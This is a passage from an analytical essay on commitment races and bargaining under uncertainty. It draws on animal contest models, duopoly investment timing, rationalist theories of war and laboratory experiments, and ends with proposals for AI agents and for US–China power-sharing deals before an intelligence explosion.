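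How much knowledge reduces fighting depends partly on whether winners are hurt as well as losers. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2007), in *Social Eavesdropping*, studied a similar game in which both are hurt. If a fight lowers each animal's payoff by 4 in the example, animals that don't know their own strength become much more cautious, playing Hawk a quarter of the time and fighting in about 6% of encounters. The threshold for informed animals is still 0.8, because an animal at the threshold never wins, so harm to winners doesn't affect it. Knowledge then reduces fighting only from about 6% to 4% of encounters.

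Knowing it is weak deters an animal less when strength is a poorer predictor of who will win. If the stronger animal wins only three times in four, the threshold in the original example falls to 0.71, and fights occur in about 8% of encounters. As the outcome approaches a coin toss, the fight rate rises towards the 25% found in the ignorant population. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt also found, in a more general version of their model, that animals are more willing to fight when the outcome is less predictable.

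Information about opponents reduces fighting further. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt modelled animals that watch each other's contests, and found that an animal should be more reluctant to challenge one it has seen win. With the numbers used here, an animal that has won a fight itself should challenge another winner only if its strength is above about 0.98. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt cite experiments in which male Siamese fighting fish were more willing to fight males they had seen lose than those they had seen win. An earlier model gave every animal the same chance of winning, so a victory was not evidence of strength. That model predicted instead that watching would lead to more fights, because a victory would scare off later opponents.

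Not knowing one's own strength can be a reason to fight. According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 11 Summary*, which accompanies a textbook chapter on animal contests, fighting and remembering the result is the best way for an animal to learn its own ability. An animal that loses can revise its estimate and avoid the next fight. An agent that has irrevocably committed to a demand can still learn that it is weak, but it can no longer drop the demand.

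The animals resemble two parties that commit at the same time, since neither sees the other's choice. In the pie example, ignorance discouraged commitment because an agent could wait, learn its strength and then bargain. The animals must act without waiting to learn more, and they clash more often when they know less.

### Commitment and flexibility

Economists have studied the choice between committing and waiting most closely in firms that build capacity for a new market. Building early can discourage a rival from building as much, but waiting lets a firm adjust its plans once it knows what demand or costs will be.

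Spencer and Brander (1992), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*, considered a firm that must do all its investing either before or after this uncertainty is resolved. With a linear demand curve, they found that committing early is better only if the uncertainty is not too large, according to the literature review in Ruble's *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty* (2016).

An example adapted from Ruble shows why. Two firms, A and B, sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their total output. Each unit of output needs one unit of equipment, which costs 50 if bought now. If the cost is certain to stay at 50, each firm earns 278 when both wait. If A instead buys 25 units now, B buys only 12.5 units, down from the 16.7 it would buy if both waited, and A earns 312.5.

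Now suppose the later cost is equally likely to be 30 or 70. A firm that waits can produce a lot if equipment turns out cheap and little if it turns out expensive. When both wait, each earns 544 if the cost is 30 and 100 if it is 70, an average of 322. A still averages 312.5 if it buys its 25 units now, so it does better to wait. If the later cost were 40 or 60, waiting would average only 289, and A would commit.

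A also takes a large risk by buying early, even though it earns 312.5 on average. If the cost falls to 30, A earns only 62.5, while B earns 506. Liu (2005) found a similar pattern in a model where only the first firm to move is uncertain about demand. That firm keeps its advantage if demand turns out moderate, but earns less than the firm that waited if demand is far from what it expected.

The choice between committing and waiting is less stark if a firm can commit only part of its investment early. In Maggi (1996), *Endogenous Leadership in a New Market*, one of two identical firms commits early and the other waits to see how the market develops. They end up the same size if the market proves highly profitable, and different sizes if it is about as profitable as expected or less. According to Ruble, committing is less costly in Maggi's model because the early firm can add capacity later.

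Suppose the later cost is again either 30 or 70, and A buys 15 units now. If equipment becomes cheap, A buys more and matches B. If it becomes expensive, A stops at 15, and B buys 7.5 units instead of 10. A averages about 328, more than it would get by waiting or by buying 25 units now.

A bargainer can do much the same by binding itself to a minimum and leaving the rest open. In the first row of the pie example, A could bind itself to accept no less than 54. It would then get 54 if it proves weak and could bargain for the usual 60 if it proves strong. Its average would be 57, compared with 54 from a fixed demand. In this case, not knowing its strength gives A a reason to commit only to a minimum and bargain over the rest later.

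Dewit and Leahy (1999), in *Fighting over Uncertain Demand*, let both firms choose when to invest. Each firm makes more profit if it can adjust to demand, but it also wants to avoid being the one that waits while the other commits. The outcome depends on how uncertain demand is:

- With little uncertainty, both commit early whatever the other does. They invest too much and earn less than if both had waited.
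- With more uncertainty, each wants to do what the other does. Both committing and both waiting are equilibria, and both firms prefer the second.
- With a great deal of uncertainty, both wait.

If one firm has lower costs, it still commits at levels of uncertainty where its rival would rather wait. If the cost difference is large enough, the only outcome in the middle range of uncertainty is that the low-cost firm leads and the other follows. The low-cost firm is like the bargainer who commits because it is fairly sure it is stronger.

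*Investment timing under uncertainty in oligopoly* (2006) shows that the speed of investment also matters. If a firm can complete its investment at once, one firm may take the lead while the other waits. In the paper's example, Sony gained an advantage over Philips by having a compact disc plant running in the United States before Philips decided to build one. If investment takes time, and each firm can see that its rival has started before settling the final size of its own investment, either both invest early or both wait. Early investment is then mainly defensive, because a firm that delays would see its rival expand. In the titanium dioxide industry, where plants took at least four years to build, Kerr-McGee announced its plans before Du Pont had finished expanding, and Du Pont had to revise its own.

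These models support the idea that uncertainty can stop a race, but they apply only partly to hawkish commitments. The firms don't know whether the market will be good or bad for both of them, and waiting becomes more valuable as the possible outcomes spread out. In the pie example, one party's strength is the other's weakness, so each gets 50 on average if both wait, however unequal they may turn out to be. The prospect of a fight is what deters an early demand there. A clash may also do more damage in bargaining, because incompatible demands can destroy much of what the parties are bargaining over, whereas firms that both build too much earn lower profits.

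### Being tough only if one proves strong

All the demands for the pie so far were unconditional, so an agent that turned out to be weak was stuck with its demand. An agent could instead commit at the early date to demand 70 if it turns out to be the stronger one, and to bargain as usual if it doesn't.

If A does this while B waits, A gets 70 when strong and 40 when weak, an average of 55. If both do it, only one will be strong, so only one demand takes effect. The stronger gets 70, the weaker accepts 30, and they never fight. Each averages 50, the same as if both had waited. A party that waited while the other made this commitment would average 45, so each has a reason to make it.

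| | B waits | B will demand 70 only if strong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A waits | 50 | 45 |
| A will demand 70 only if strong | 55 | 50 |

*A's average payoff when a fight leaves the stronger party with 45.*

An agent can make this kind of commitment before it knows anything about its own strength, because it will never have to carry it out while weak. The commitment makes the eventual division less equal, but it need not cause any fights if both sides can tell who is stronger.

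The commitment works only if B can verify that A is bound by it and that A is the stronger party. A's strength is usually harder to verify. If B has to take A's word for it, a weak A can claim to be strong in the hope of getting 70 instead of 40, so B has no more reason to believe a conditional demand than an unconditional one. In the pie example, B would know the claim was false because B would know that it was the stronger party. In less simple cases, each party may know a lot about its own strength but very little about the other's.

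McNamara and Houston's animals are in that position. An animal that plays Hawk only above a certain strength follows a conditional rule, but two animals that follow it correctly still fight when both are above the threshold. These fights make up the remaining 4% of encounters in the numerical example. If both animals could reliably see which was stronger, the weaker would yield because it would be certain to lose, and there would be no fights.

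Errors in measuring strength can bring back the race to commit. Suppose that the conditional commitment takes effect on the basis of an early test, and that one time in five the test wrongly identifies each party as the stronger. Both are then bound to demand 70 before the error is discovered, and they fight. If both commit, each averages 45.5, less than the 50 each would get if both waited. But if only one commits, it averages 52 and the other averages 43.5. Each is therefore better off committing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had waited, as in a prisoner's dilemma. An unconditional demand for 70 would have been too risky for either party, but the condition makes committing attractive enough that both do it, and they fight when the test is wrong.

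A condition about strength rewards an agent for appearing stronger than it is, but unlike the escape clause that the Center on Long-Term Risk considered, it doesn't directly reward a rival for making an incompatible commitment.

### Is the race about time or knowledge?

A reader who replied to *The Commitment Races problem* objected that Kokotajlo had neglected uncertainty about the future. The reader argued that a commitment gives up options that may turn out to matter. People are reluctant to make serious commitments even though they can usually go back on them with some damage to their reputation, so an agent that could truly bind itself should be far more reluctant. An agent that is better at predicting consequences would also risk less by making good commitments. On this view, agents win the race by knowing more rather than by committing earlier, and the more powerful agents will usually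 win.

Kokotajlo replied that his argument already weighed the value of learning more against the pressure to commit early. He agreed that knowledge matters as well as time, but denied that knowing more always gives an agent more power. Suppose one agent knows almost nothing and commits to going to war unless the other accepts a plan that benefits the first agent. If the other agent knows enough to foresee this commitment, and is cowardly, it will go along with the plan.

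The argument depends heavily on the other agent being cowardly. In the first row of the pie example, a strong B would fight an ignorant agent that demanded 70, leaving the ignorant agent worse off for making the demand. In the second row, even a strong B would give way. Kokotajlo's answer is convincing for the second row, but in the first it works only for modest demands.

Suppose A can either lock in a demand now or first learn how strong it is, at the risk that B, still ignorant, will commit in the meantime. If a fight leaves the stronger party with 45, the most A can safely demand now is about 54. If A learns its strength before B commits, it can demand 89 if strong and 54 if weak, an average of 71.5. If B commits to 54 first, A is left with 46. A therefore does better to learn first unless the chance that B commits in the meantime is more than about 69%.

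If a fight leaves the stronger party with only 25, A can safely demand 74 now. Waiting to learn its strength would raise A's average payoff to 81.5, but if B demands 74 first, A is left with 26. In this case, a 14% chance that B will commit first is enough to make A commit immediately. When a fight would hurt the stronger party more, an agent gains less by learning its strength and loses more by committing second.

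Both calculations assume that A can learn about its own strength without learning what B has committed to. That may be difficult because strength in a bargain is relative, and an agent that investigates how it compares with a rival may also discover the rival's commitments. In Kokotajlo's account, a consequentialist would give in to those commitments once it knew of them.

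## What does research on war say about uncertain and shifting power?

Political scientists have long asked why states sometimes fight wars they know will be destructive when they could agree on a settlement instead. Much of their answer concerns power that is uncertain or about to change, so it is directly relevant to agents that do not know how strong they will be.

In the study of war, a "commitment problem" means that a state cannot bind itself to future restraint. If it promises not to exploit its strength later, nobody believes it, because nobody can hold it to the promise. A commitment race has almost the opposite cause, which is that agents can bind themselves to toughness. A court that enforced every contract would solve a commitment problem, since states could then make promises that others believed, but it would make a commitment race worse if it also enforced bets like the one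 Schelling's house buyer made.

### Private knowledge of strength

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sets out the puzzle with an example much like the earlier one of two equals dividing a pie. Two players can split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it. In general, if A wins with probability *p*, and war costs A and B the fractions *a* and *b* of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to war, provided that they can divide the prize and neither is risk-seeking.

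The range can disappear if the players disagree about their relative power. If each is sure of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no division of $100 satisfies both. But rational players should wonder why the other side is so confident, and comparing what they know would bring their estimates together. Fearon therefore argued that ignorance alone cannot explain war. There must also be a reason why the players do not share their information, and one he identified is that they have an incentive to misstate it.

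His example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at one half if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could have gained by correcting the Russians' mistake, but they had no reason to take its word, and explaining its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

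A party that knows its opponent has private information may still choose to risk a war. *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) uses a simple model in which A demands a share and B either accepts or fights. Suppose A and B are equally strong, the prize is 100, and war would cost A 20. B knows whether war would cost it 10 or 30, but A does not. B accepts any demand up to 60 if its cost is 10, and any demand up to 80 if its cost is 30.

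If A thinks there is an 80% chance that B's cost is high, demanding 80 gives A an average of 70, because A has an 80% chance of getting 80 and a 20% chance of a war worth 30 to it. Demanding 60 would avoid war but give A only 60, so A demands 80 and risks war. Announcing that its cost is low wouldn't help B, because B would say the same if its cost were high.

### Power that is about to shift

Private information explains long wars less convincingly, since the two sides learn about each other as they fight. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. He looks for causes of war that would remain even if both sides knew everything.

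Suppose two states divide the benefits of a territory every year, and either can start a war for permanent control of it. One of them is about to become much stronger. To avoid an attack now, the rising state must offer the other at least as much as it could expect from a war. The rising state can hand over all of this year's benefits and promise a generous share of later ones, but nothing will stop it from demanding better terms once it is stronger. The declining state foresees this and attacks while it still has the advantage. It fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept", rather than a later attack.

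Powell gives a condition for this. Let each year's benefits be worth 1, and let *V* be the value of the whole stream of benefits from any year onwards. *D* is what the declining state could secure by fighting now, and *R* is what the rising state could secure by fighting next year. If a benefit received next year is worth δ times as much as one received now, the declining state attacks when

*D* > 1 + δ(*V* − *R*).

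The right-hand side is the most the rising state can credibly offer, because it can give up everything this year but will keep at least *R* from next year on.

In the simplest case, the rising state's chance of winning increases once, by Δ, and a war destroys a fraction *d* of the territory's value. If the states are patient enough, the declining state attacks when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. This means the increase must be more than 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the value, and more than about 67 points if it destroys two fifths. The speed of the increase also matters. If war destroys a fifth of the value, a rise of 50 points in one year meets the condition, but the same rise spread evenly over five years does not.

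Fearon noticed that a different, hawkish kind of commitment could prevent this war. If the declining state could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not deteriorate, and it would have no reason to attack now. But the rising state might be able to bind itself too. If it committed to demanding everything that its new strength would bring, before learning of its rival's commitment, the ability to make such commitments would have led to a commitment race.

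Fearon's model of surprise attack is closer to a commitment race. Suppose that two sides are dividing a prize worth 100, that each wins it 80% of the time if it strikes first, and that each loses the equivalent of 20 by fighting. Each can then get 60 on average by attacking first, and no division of the prize gives both of them that much. Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first is often so large. He thought it more likely that smaller advantages narrow the range of possible settlements and so make other problems harder to solve. Powell treats the first-strike problem as another sudden shift in power, because a state that bargains instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first.

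Powell also disagreed with Fearon's view that a war might occur just because the parties cannot divide the prize. They could draw lots for it, with the same odds as in a war, and avoid the destruction. Even parties that like gambling would prefer this to fighting. They cannot rely on a draw because the loser may refuse to hand over the prize, so this is a commitment problem as well.

### Bargaining over future power

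A rising state could reassure its rival by agreeing to limit its own power. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) adds this option to a model with two rounds of bargaining. The states divide both a territory and the resources, such as weapons, that determine who would win a war in the next round. With this change, war never occurs in equilibrium, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been.

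To see why, suppose that war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value and that one state's chance of winning is about to rise by 30 percentage points. Under Powell's condition, its rival attacks. If the rising state gives up enough weapons to limit the increase to 20 points, its rival no longer gains by attacking, and the rising state still ends up stronger than before. Giving up the weapons is more credible than promising not to use them, because the state no longer has them to use.

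Chadefaux cites the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba as an agreement of this kind. He also cites France's withdrawal of its troops ten kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914, but the two countries were at war within days.

War becomes possible again in the model when states would lose too much by bargaining over power, or cannot bargain over it at all. Chadefaux attributes such difficulties to third parties, domestic politics, and resources that matter for more than military strength. For example, a rising power that gives up the industry that would make it strong may also lose the wealth that industry produces. Bargaining can also fail if one state cares more about the future than the other, or if there are more than two states.

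### When both sides can challenge

In the take-it-or-leave-it model, only A can bind itself to a demand. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) lets both sides bind themselves, so its model is the closest of these to a commitment race.

Each side holds part of a territory. Both decide at the same time whether to challenge the other by giving their army an irrevocable order to occupy a larger share. If neither does, nothing changes. If only one does, the other can concede or fight. If both do, they fight. Both know how strong each side is and how harmful a war would be. Each side privately knows how harmful the challenge itself would be to it, after weighing sanctions and lost goodwill against benefits such as looking tough at home.

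In a simplified example, two equally strong sides each hold 50 out of 100, and a war costs each of them 20. If only one side challenges and the other resists, the challenger wins 60% of the time. The other side can therefore expect 20 from resisting (40% of 100, minus the war's cost of 20), so it will concede up to 80, and the challenger gains 30. If both challenge, they fight on even terms and each can expect 30, only 10 more than the 20 it would get by conceding. Challenging is therefore less attractive when the other side is likely to challenge too, as in Chicken.

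If a challenge is equally likely to cost a side anything from 0 to 50, each side challenges about 43% of the time, and they fight in about 18% of cases. If a war would cost each side 30 instead of 20, a side facing a lone challenge will concede up to 90, which makes challenging more attractive. Each side then challenges half the time, and they fight in 25% of cases. Baliga and Sjöström found the same effect in their more general model, and suggest that it may explain some Cold War provocations. The Soviet leader Khrushchev apparently supported the Cuban revolution because he expected the United States to back down rather than risk a major war.

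Toughness can provoke the other side instead of deterring it. When war does little harm and moving first is a large advantage, a side that expects a challenge may challenge too, because it would otherwise lose most of what it has. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, this happens only if each further piece of land is worth less than the last, so that losing land hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. If each further piece were worth more than the last, toughness would deter, as it does in the game of Chicken.

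In the same model, a power's rise has an ambiguous effect on the risk of war. In the example, suppose that A's chance of winning rises by ten points while the territory remains evenly divided. A can now gain 40 from a lone challenge instead of 30, and B can gain only 20. This makes A more hawkish and B less so. Since a war requires both to challenge, it could become more or less likely. Baliga and Sjöström found that a slight rise in a weaker power's strength increases the risk if the established power was much stronger to begin with, or if the established power's share of the territory matched its greater strength. Once the rising power is strong enough, the established power becomes so cautious that the risk falls.

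In Powell's model, a declining state attacks to prevent a future loss of power. In Baliga and Sjöström's basic game, the declining state has already lost power and has no later round to worry about, so it becomes more cautious.

### Two routes to victory

Very unequal states sometimes go to war, even though it may seem that the weaker one could not rationally expect to do well. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024) points to wars such as the one between the United States and Japan in 1941, in which one side had at least three times the other's material capabilities. In the paper's model, two countries bargain over two periods. Each knows its own military capabilities and its resolve, meaning its willingness to bear the costs of war, but not the other's.

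Two countries can go to war even when both know which is stronger. The strong country makes a harsh offer because it hopes the weak one will collapse in the first battle, so that it never has to make concessions. The weak country refuses because it hopes to survive that battle and then find that its enemy lacks the resolve to continue. Both can be optimistic because they are uncertain about different things. This result requires that the weak country's prospects in war depend more on capabilities than on resolve, and that the strong country's depend more on resolve.

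Debs also reinterprets Powell's condition. For a shift of a given size, the condition is easier to satisfy when the rising state starts out weaker, because attacking it is then more attractive.

### Shifting power in the laboratory

*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) used laboratory experiments to separate the effects of private information and the commitment problem. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was about to shift, private information made no significant difference.

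In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested the commitment problem with students in Nanjing. Each pair bargained over 10 tokens, then over another 10. In both stages, a "rising" player made an offer and a "declining" player either accepted it or fought for all 20 tokens. Fighting cost each player 5 tokens. In the basic version, the declining player had an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage and a 30% chance in the second.

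A first-stage fight was therefore worth 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player could offer no more than 10 in the first stage and had no reason to offer anything in the second, so in theory the declining player should always fight at once. If the initial chance of winning is 70%, fighting is worth only 9 tokens, and the rising player can offer enough to prevent it.

| Version of the game | Prediction | Declining players who fought in the first stage |
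| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic version | War | 56.6% |
| 70% initial chance of winning | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player's second offer is binding | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players can exchange messages first | War | 28.9% |
| Same partner and roles for all 20 rounds | War | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token each | War | 71.8% |

*Results from Abbink and colleagues, with 40 to 80 participants in each version.*

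The first three rows support the theory's account of what makes war more likely, but not its prediction that war is either certain or impossible. Binding promises prevented war less than the theory predicts, partly because rising players often promised too little. Their two offers added up to less than 11 tokens in 42% of cases. In the version with messages, many pairs agreed to split the 20 tokens equally, although under the theory they had no reason to honour that agreement.

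Abbink and colleagues say that comparing the first two rows tests larger against smaller shifts in power. But the prediction in their game depends only on the declining player's initial chance of winning, so the result also fits Debs's point about how weak the rising side is at first.

### If neither side knows who will be strong

In these experiments, both players knew from the start of each round which of them would become stronger. In most models of private information, each side knows more about itself than its opponent does. Agents that don't know their own future strength lack some of the reasons to fight that arise in these settings.

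In the earlier example, war costs B either 10 or 30. If neither side knows which, B expects war to cost it 26 and will accept any demand up to 76. A demands 76, and they never fight. B gets 24, the same as its average when it knew its cost, while A gets 76 instead of an average of 70. But if B later learns that its cost is 10, it will want to abandon the deal, because it could get 40 by fighting and the deal gives it only 24.

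Not knowing who will rise also removes the reason for a preventive attack. Suppose two states are equally strong today, but next year one of them will have an 80% chance of winning a war, and neither knows which. On average, each still expects an even chance of winning next year, so neither gains by attacking now. If they learn who will rise before the shift, the state that will become weaker has a reason to attack, at least if war destroys only a fifth of what they are fighting over. An agreement to share power would have to come before they learn this, or else reduce the coming shift, as in Chadefaux's model.

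Simultaneous commitments remain dangerous when neither side knows which is stronger. In the simplified version of Baliga and Sjöström's game, two sides that know they are equally strong fight in 18% of cases. If they know only that each is equally likely to be the stronger, and neither learns more before it has to respond, their average payoffs are the same, so they challenge each other just as often and still fight in 18% of cases.

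## Would agents behind a veil of ignorance rule out hawkish commitments?

Two sides that don't know which of them is stronger may still challenge each other if each decides alone. They might do better to agree on a shared policy before they find out. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed something like this for agents that don't even know what they will value.

### From merging agents to a veil of ignorance

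Ngo asked how a group of idealised agents might merge into one, and worked through five proposals, each answering an objection to the one before. In the first, the merged agent maximises a weighted sum of the original agents' utilities, and the agents bargain over the weights. This misses some gains when the agents hold different beliefs. For example, two agents that disagree about the weather would both like to bet on it. In the second proposal, the weights therefore shift over time towards the agents that predict most accurately.

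That still leaves out some trades between agents in different circumstances. Ngo's example is an agent that wants paperclips but is in a universe where staples are easier to make. It would make staples for an agent that wants them if that agent made paperclips in universes where those are easier. But it can make this deal only if it honours terms it would have accepted before learning which universe it was in. The third proposal therefore requires each agent to obey the commitments that versions of itself from earlier in its reasoning would have made. This brings back the commitment race, because each agent gains if an even earlier version of itself had resolved to accept only favourable deals.

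In Proposal 4, agents also obey the commitments they would have made before knowing who they were or what they valued. Ngo's reason is that nobody in that position would want destructive commitment races later.

He then objects that a thick enough veil hides everything about an agent, including its beliefs, so the answer depends only on its prior. An agent that doesn't know who it is or what it wants has no obvious way to tell what its prior is.

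These commitments are useful only if other agents believe them, so under Proposal 5, agents should adopt whichever prior is best for cooperation, which means one that is clearly not cherry-picked and that many kinds of agents can easily reason about. Ngo calls this a Schelling prior, after Schelling's observation that people can often coordinate without talking by choosing whatever stands out. For example, if two people win a prize for naming the same side of a coin, most say heads. Ngo concedes that the result is computationally intractable and describes an ideal agent more than one anybody could build.

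The argument depends on five premises:

1. Behind the veil, an agent does not know which party it will be or what it will value.
2. From that position, a policy that allows commitment races looks worse than one that rules them out.
3. All agents use the same prior, so they all arrive at the same policy.
4. Each agent keeps to the policy after it learns who it is.
5. The other agents can tell that it will.

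If all five premises hold, no agent enters a commitment race. Whether agents keep to a policy that no longer suits them is mainly a question about updateless agents. The second and third premises raise separate problems.

### What a shared policy has to weigh

Let *p* be the probability that an agent will turn out to be strong. Compared with a policy of restraint, a hawkish policy makes a strong agent better off by *G* and a weak agent worse off by *L*. An agent that maximises its expected utility behind the veil chooses the hawkish policy only if

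*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

Both *G* and *L* must include the cost of fights, which reduce what the strong gain and add to what the weak lose.

For example, a hawkish policy might give the strong party 90% of a pie and the weak party 10%, while a restrained policy would give each party half. An agent is equally likely to be either party.

| | If strong | If weak | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility equal to the share: 90:10 split | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
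| Utility equal to the share: even split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Square-root utility: 90:10 split | 0.949 | 0.316 | 0.632 |
| Square-root utility: even split | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

If utility rises in proportion to the share, *G* and *L* are both 0.4 and the policies tie. Any risk of a fight then makes the hawkish policy worse. For example, if one meeting in ten ends in a fight that leaves both parties with nothing, the strong party averages 0.81 and the weak party 0.09, so *G* falls to 0.31 and *L* rises to 0.41.

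With square-root utility, each extra unit is worth less than the last, so the agent prefers the 50:50 split even without any fights. The 90:10 gamble is worth the same to it as a certain 40% of the pie.

The tie under proportional utility also holds with more than two parties. Suppose ten agents have 10 units each, and one of them will become strong enough to take 5 units from each of the others. Each agent has a one in ten chance of gaining 45 units and a nine in ten chance of losing 5, so both sides of the condition equal 4.5. Taking from the weak only redistributes resources, and an agent equally likely to be anyone expects the same average share however they are distributed. Its expected share falls only if some resources are destroyed in the process.

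Here a shared policy differs most from a commitment that an agent makes alone. In the earlier example, a party that alone committed to demanding 70 if it proved strong gained 5 units on average, at the other's expense. If both parties adopt the same commitment, neither gains on average. Parties with square-root utility would reject it because, not knowing which share they would get, they prefer a 60:40 division to a 70:30 one.

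An agent that thinks it will probably be strong may favour a hawkish policy. With the square-root figures, it does so if *p* is above about 62%. But if one party has a 62% chance of being the stronger, the other has only a 38% chance and wants restraint. Because they now have some information about their future power, they no longer agree on a policy.

Agents may also want to prevent races without banning every hawkish demand. If both parties can see who is stronger, a rule that the stronger one takes 90% never causes a clash. Agents could even prefer this rule to restraint if restraint meant long haggling. If haggling used up a tenth of the pie, an agent with proportional utility would expect 45% under restraint and 50% under the hawkish rule. An agent with square-root utility would prefer the hawkish rule only if haggling used up more than a fifth of the pie. Ngo's claim that agents behind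 the veil would reject destructive races is therefore easier to defend than the claim that they would reject all hawkish commitments.

### Sharing power before anyone has won

Real parties usually know who they are and what they want, but they may not know how powerful they will become. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from Forethought, which researches the transition to very advanced AI, considers what they could gain by making a deal while they are still uncertain. The paper's main example is a deal between the United States and China before an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid AI progress that could let one country control nearly all future resources.

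Suppose the winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If utility is the base-10 logarithm of resources, each tenfold increase is worth the same, so winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0. At even odds, each country's expected utility is 2, the same as getting 100 units for certain. Sharing equally would give each country 5,000.

More generally, a country with probability *p* of winning values its chances as much as receiving 10^(4*p*) units for certain. The gain from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each country receives that amount.

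| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other would accept | What remains, as a share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

Both countries would accept an even split as long as each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. Outside that range, the country more likely to win would rather take its chances than accept 5,000 units, though there is always a more lopsided deal that both would prefer to no deal.

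Forethought also shows that the gain from a deal tends to shrink as the countries learn more. If they are rational, their estimate of the odds already reflects what they expect to happen, so on average it will not change. But a shift away from even odds reduces the gain by more than an equal shift towards even odds increases it. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, the gain is about 84% of the total. If that chance is equally likely to become 70% or 90%, the gain becomes 94% at 70% or 60% at 90%, an average of about 77%.

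The leader might still want to wait, since its bargaining position could improve. Suppose the countries split the gain equally whenever they make a deal. With an 80% chance of winning, the leader would get about 5,790 units today. If it waits, it gets either 5,310 or 6,990, a gamble it values at about 6,090. The other country would get 4,210 today but values waiting at only 3,760. A deal today that gives the leader 6,150 and the other country 3,850 is therefore worth more to each country than waiting. Forethought concludes that the weaker side can pay the stronger side to agree early.

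These results depend on both countries being risk-averse. If their utility rose in proportion to resources, they would gain almost nothing by sharing unless the struggle for control was destructive, as in the 90:10 example.

Their ignorance also leaves open who gets what. If each country is equally likely to win, any division that gives each more than 100 of the 10,000 units is better for both than gambling on who wins. If China bound itself to demand 9,800, the United States would do better to accept the remaining 200 than to refuse. Because the countries are so risk-averse, each has much to gain by committing first. They would agree on an even split if they did not know which country they would be, but not knowing which country will win leaves them with a bargaining problem, and possibly a commitment race.

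Forethought compares such deals to the veil of ignorance used by the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls. Harsanyi showed that people behind a complete veil who maximise their expected utility would choose the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of utilities. Rawls thought they would choose the one best for whoever ends up worst off. People following Rawls's rule would reject the 90:10 split whatever *p* and *G* are, because the weak party would get only 10%, while those following Harsanyi's could accept it if the strong gain enough. Forethought notes that the analogy is imperfect, since countries face only a partial veil and philosophers dispute how to interpret Harsanyi's result.

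### Why agents might pay not to know

Information can make everyone worse off if it arrives before they have made a deal. Forethought's appendix gives a smaller example. Two people each have an even chance of ending up with 100 units while the other gets 25. They have square-root utility, so without a deal each has an expected utility of 7.5, the same as from a guaranteed 56.25 units. If they agree in advance to share equally, each gets 62.5 units. But if they learn who will get the 100 units before they agree, the lucky one has no reason to share. Each would therefore pay up to 6.25 units beforehand to prevent them both from finding out.

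Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, derived this result for a whole market. He showed that risk-averse traders would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading, because an earlier announcement would expose each of them to the risk that their own holdings would lose value. An announcement after they had traded would not expose them to that risk.

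He also noted that early information can be useful when people can still decide what to produce. An announcement then helps them avoid investing in the wrong things, and this benefit may outweigh the loss of insurance. Two countries might likewise need to know more about a new technology to use it well. If they agreed on how to share the gains before learning more, they could have both the insurance and the information.

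Agents that hope to stay ignorant face a further problem in Hirshleifer's paper, because each would like to be the only one who knows. In his numerical example, every trader will have 200 units of corn if one state of the world occurs and 80 if another does. Telling everyone in advance which state will occur benefits nobody, because the traders are identical and have nothing to exchange. But a trader who alone knew that the first state was coming could sell their claims to corn in the second and end up with 333 units instead of 200. A trader who alone knew that the second state was coming could end up with 200 instead of 80. These gains come at the expense of the other traders.

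Parties to an early deal have the same motive to investigate their own prospects in secret. A country that discovered it was almost certain to win would no longer want to share equally, and one that discovered it would lose would be eager to. But secret knowledge may be harder to exploit in a negotiation between two countries than in a large market, where nobody notices what one trader does. If one country suddenly refused to share, the other would have reason to suspect it had learned something.

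### Keeping to an early deal

The two countries will eventually find out who is ahead. Forethought accepts that a country confident of taking nearly everything would then have a strong reason to break the deal. Sanctions and loss of reputation would not deter it much, since it would no longer depend on anyone else's goodwill once it controlled everything.

Forethought suggests several ways to make a deal hold:

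- The countries could grow in step, so that neither could gain a decisive advantage from a single violation and each had time to retaliate against small ones.
- Each could give AI systems the power to enforce the deal, even against the country that built them.
- They could build a military force together, under the control of AI systems bound to uphold the terms.

All of these approaches require each country to see what the other is doing. A country might develop the decisive technology in secret, or claim that its AI systems would enforce the deal when they would not. The second approach also relies on the kind of commitment device that makes commitment races dangerous, because a country that can bind itself to share can probably also bind itself to demand 90%. Forethought is unsure whether such a deal is possible, but is more hopeful than not.

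Another concern is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough, and would later see that their reasoning was poor even given what they knew at the time. Losing a bet does not by itself mean that making it was a mistake. When Russia distributed vouchers for shares of national wealth in the 1990s, most people sold them almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

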